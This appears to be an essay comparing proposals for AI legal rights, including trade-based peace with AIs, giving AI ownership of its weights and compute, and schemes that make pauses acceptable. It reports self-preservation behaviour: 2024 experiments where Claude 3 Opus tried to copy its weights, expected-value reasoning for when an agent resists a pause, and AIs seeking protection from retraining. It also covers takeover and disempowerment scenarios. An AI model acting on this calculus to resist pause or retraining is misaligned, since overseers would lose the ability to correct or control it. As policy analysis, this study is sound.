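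An AI could trade with humans, for example by designing a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. A court could enforce a single sale like this, but not a general agreement between AIs and humans not to attack each other, because the winner of a war could destroy the court.

Each trade is worth far less than a successful attack, but the parties can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 trades at 3 each, a party has earned 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. A party that expects to trade for long enough therefore does better by staying peaceful.

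The AI would also need the right to own what it earned, or its developer could take the money. It would need the right to sue anyone who damaged it, or people could demand its earnings by threatening to destroy it. Salib and Goldstein describe how the Portuguese Inquisition made its victims surrender all their assets, which gave it a reason to pursue rich merchants. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones because they could not recover loans from anyone the Inquisition had imprisoned.

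The calculation leaves out the chance that trade will end early. Salib and Goldstein say that giving less weight to later gains would generally mean only that more trades were necessary. But if each trade has a fixed chance of being the last, the expected total is 3 divided by that chance:

- With a chance of 0.05 percent, trade is worth 6,000, more than an attack.
- With a chance of 0.1 percent, trade is worth 3,000, so attacking pays better however long the parties plan to trade.

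AI companies replace their models often, so a model might expect to trade for only a short time. A right to own money would give it little reason to be patient if its developer could retire it next month.

Even when trade is worth more than 5,000, each side has to trust the other. If the other side attacks, a side that also attacks gets 1,000, while a side that offers to trade gets nothing. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should trade only if it thinks the other is less than 50 percent likely to attack. If trade is worth 5,100, the limit falls to about 9 percent. Salib and Goldstein argue that a law granting rights would help by showing the AI that humans intended to trade.

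They support the general idea with research on people. In one randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But trade does not always prevent war, as Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

### When trade would fail

Trade can only restrain an AI that wants something humans can sell. Salib and Goldstein think an AI would usually want computing power, because almost any goal requires it. That is reasonable for an AI with large, lasting projects, but less convincing for systems like the OpenAI agents that coordinated in July 2026, which were trying to pass a test and had no obvious use for money. Other AI systems might mainly want to keep their present goals. They would try to buy a promise that nobody would retrain them, which a careful host might refuse to sell,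 whatever they offered.

Humans also need something to offer once AI can do every job better than they can. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that a busy expert gains by leaving some work to others. A tax lawyer who earns 1,000 dollars an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose 500 dollars in fees, so she pays an accountant 300 dollars instead. An AI that was short of chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers, because people don't need AI chips to live. If the AI were short of electricity instead, it would have a reason to take power from humans. Homes and data centres often draw on the same grid, so nobody can rule this case out.

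The plan also requires courts to protect an AI against the company that made it. Salib and Goldstein expect judges to apply whatever the law says, and point out that governments rarely tax foreign companies into ruin, even though those companies cannot vote. But a foreign company has offices elsewhere and lawyers who keep working if a government raids one of its buildings. If an AI running on its developer's servers sued that developer, the developer could pause it before the hearing. A developer could also delete a model shortly before a new law protected it.

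Finally, Salib and Goldstein's argument applies only to AIs that are neither too weak nor too strong, a range they expect to be wide. They class today's systems as too weak because humans can reliably control them, so there is no conflict for rights to prevent. An extremely powerful AI would have no need to trade if it could take everything while losing almost nothing. Property could help an AI become more powerful, since it could spend its earnings on research, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let an AI keep its rights only if it did not use its wealth to increase its ability to harm humans. They would also deny it rights to copy itself, to improve itself and to keep its activities private.

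### Giving AI its weights and computing power

Sekatskaya (2026), a philosopher at the universities of Bochum and Cologne, proposes a "synthetic social contract" in *Against Coercion* with future AI systems that have lasting goals and a stable character. Under this contract, deleting such a system would be a crime. The system would own its weights and the computing resources it needs to exist, and nobody would be allowed to take them, just as nobody may take a person's organs.

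Sekatskaya argues that the threat of deletion teaches AI systems to hide their goals. She cites experiments from 2024 with Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model. In one setting, the model tried to copy its weights elsewhere 35 to 80 percent of the time when it had information about new training that conflicted with its values, and 0.5 percent of the time without that information. This is good evidence that some training plans can provoke resistance, but it does not show that a model would become trustworthy if it owned its servers.

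The proposal would remove much of the hosts' power to pause an AI, because a technician who switched off machines the AI owned would be interfering with its property. Sekatskaya would not make a temporary pause a crime, but she counts "interruption" without the AI's consent as a form of manipulation. A utility could still disconnect the building, but doing so would be slow and would probably lead to a lawsuit.

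Making the property impossible to take away creates another problem, because the AI would escape an important part of an owner's responsibility. A bank would not lend against chips it could never seize, and a victim of the AI's fraud could not claim them as damages.

Copying makes the right to computing power harder to limit. If a population started with 10,000 chips and doubled ten times, and every new copy had the same right, it would have a claim to 10.24 million chips, nearly two thirds of the world's stock of AI computing power at the end of 2025. Sekatskaya acknowledges that lawmakers would have to decide how to count copies, and wants to extend rights gradually as each side earns the other's trust.

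She argues that humans should give up control because they cannot permanently control something faster and more intelligent than they are. If she is right, they would eventually lose the power to pause. But they could still use that power for years before then, and they would need it most if they had trusted the wrong system.

### Making a pause acceptable

A less drastic approach would keep the pause and give the AI a reason to accept it. *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) presents law professor Wulf Kaal's argument that an agent that has earned a good reputation could lose its record by resisting a pause. If its record is safe and most of what it wants can wait, the agent may do better by stopping and resuming later.

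An example with invented numbers shows the reasoning. Suppose an agent expects its future work to be worth 100 to it, and a short pause would reduce this to 95. If it resists, it has a 50 percent chance of escaping the pause and keeping the full 100. Otherwise its host catches it and destroys its record, leaving it with nothing. Then:

- Resisting is worth 50 percent of 100, or 50.
- Accepting a short pause is worth 95, so the agent should accept.
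- Accepting an indefinite pause with a 30 percent chance of a restart is worth 30 percent of 95, or 28.5, so the agent should resist.

Kaal adds that the incentive to accept a pause weakens if somebody might wrongly destroy the record, by mistake or for gain. In the example, even a short pause stops being worth accepting once that risk exceeds about 47 percent. It therefore matters who can prevent the destruction, and a promise from the host is worth less if the host would gain by breaking it.

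*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) argues that even an AI with a basic right to continued existence would have no right to avoid a pause that preserved its weights and current state. Such a pause would restrict the AI's liberty, as quarantine restricts a sick person's, and the law already allows quarantine with proper safeguards. The paper also suggests how a court could protect an AI during a pause.

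Under the proposed scheme, a specialised AI without rights of its own would watch for signs of danger and could pause a system immediately. A board of humans and AI systems would then review the case. Because the paused system could not attend, a human or another AI it had named in advance would speak for it. The board would have to reconsider the case periodically, because a pause that never ended would amount to deletion.

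Under this scheme the pause would come before the hearing, which is important for safety because even an urgent court order can take weeks. The scheme's weak point is that the pause could lead to compulsory retraining, which Alexander and Simon compare to psychiatric treatment. An AI that wanted to keep its goals might fear retraining as much as deletion, and so resist the pause.

Anthropic has already carried out part of this plan without any new law, by promising to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. Storing the weights costs far less than running every old model, so this promise should be easier to believe than the expensive ones that Salib and Goldstein criticise. But it also offers the AI less, because a model that is stored and never run cannot pursue any goals.

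### Losing control without a war

Several prominent people, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Harari, oppose rights for AI because they fear losing the power to switch it off. Hoel and Aguirre's *The Rights Monster* (2026) argues that giving AI almost any rights, including allowing companies made up only of machines, leads to human disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes permanent disempowerment as a state in which people might still be numerous and prosperous but could never regain real influence over where civilisation is going.

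Peaceful trade could leave companies without human owners holding half of the world's wealth. Suppose they start with 1 percent, and their wealth grows by 20 percent a year while everyone else's grows by 5 percent. They would reach half after about 34 years, or after about 13 years if their wealth grew by 50 percent a year. Nobody would have to steal anything or break a contract, and most humans might be richer than before.

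Salib and Goldstein's game does not capture this danger, because its payoffs measure how much each side gets, not who makes the decisions. In one of their examples, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both should accept any peaceful division that gives them more. Now suppose the AI has a 95 percent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 5 percent. The AI can expect about 90 percent from fighting, and humans about 5 percent. Peace is still possible, but only on terms that leave humans with less than a tenth of the total.

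Governments could respond by taxing or closing machine-owned companies. Alexander and Simon point out that a state can dissolve the companies it creates, so AI systems with only a company's rights would still be within its control. But a state might hesitate to dissolve companies that ran its hospitals and paid much of its tax, just as the Pentagon took months to give up Claude.

A ban on rights would not remove this danger entirely. Humans could own every company and still let AI systems make all the decisions. Under a ban, though, a human owner could legally take the decisions back, provided somebody still knew how to run the business.

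### Splitting personhood into parts

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can divide up, so legislators could give AI systems some of them without the rest. They borrow the idea from research on property rights, which can be split so that one person may farm a field that only someone else can sell. Similarly, an AI system might be able to sign contracts and face penalties but not vote, and nobody would have to decide whether it is conscious.

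Leibo and colleagues' main example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If the agent later harms somebody, the victim has no one to sue. They compare the agent to a ship with a distant or unknown owner. A court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the victim, and they suggest that courts could seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software in the same way.

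Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, read the law on ships differently. They argue that arresting a ship only lets a court reach absent or unknown owners, and does not make the ship a person. If so, the precedent is even more useful to a cautious legislator, because it suggests that a court could seize an ownerless agent's assets without first giving the agent any rights.

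Some rights are of little use without others, which limits how freely a legislator can grant them separately. A right to make contracts is of little use to an AI that cannot keep its earnings, as is a right to sue if the AI's opponent can have it paused until the deadline has passed. The source of an AI's rights also affects how easily they can be withdrawn. Alexander and colleagues distinguish companies, which the law creates, from humans, whose personhood the law only recognises. A legislature can fairly easily take back the rights of a legal person that the law created. If it declared that an AI system was a person by nature, later legislatures would have much less freedom to reverse that decision.

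### The choices open to a legislator

The table gives the main options, from the fewest rights to the most.

| Choice | Dependence on hosts | The AI's incentives | Power to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep AI as property | Almost complete, apart from what intermediaries hold | Nothing to gain from openness, and little to lose by resisting if it expects deletion | Full |
| Let courts seize the assets of ownerless agents | Almost complete | A reason to hide its assets | Full |
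| Protect stored weights and review long pauses | Almost complete | A reason to accept short pauses, if it trusts the reviewers | Full for short pauses, slower for long ones |
| Allow AI-run companies with a human member | Slightly lower | A business to lose, though the member can close it at any time | Full, and officials can also freeze the company's money |
| Grant contract and property rights and the right to sue | Falls as the AI's savings grow | A reason to keep trading, if it expects a long future | Weaker on any machines the AI owns |
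| Give AI its weights and computing power permanently | Lowest | Less fear of deletion, but also less need to cooperate | Mostly lost |

Protecting stored weights and reviewing long pauses seem to be the best first steps. These steps make a pause easier for an AI to accept and give a dangerous population no money. If they prove unnecessary, humans will have used little more than some storage space and reviewers' time.

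Property is harder to take back. A legislature could repeal an AI system's right to own servers, but the system would know about the bill before the vote and would have a reason to move its assets or resist. Legislators who wanted to test Salib and Goldstein's idea could lower this risk by letting an AI own money but not the machines it runs on. The AI could save money and buy computing time, but only from a host that could still pause it. Courts would have to watch for intermediaries who bought machines on its behalf, and make sure its money was still there when the host restarted it after a pause.
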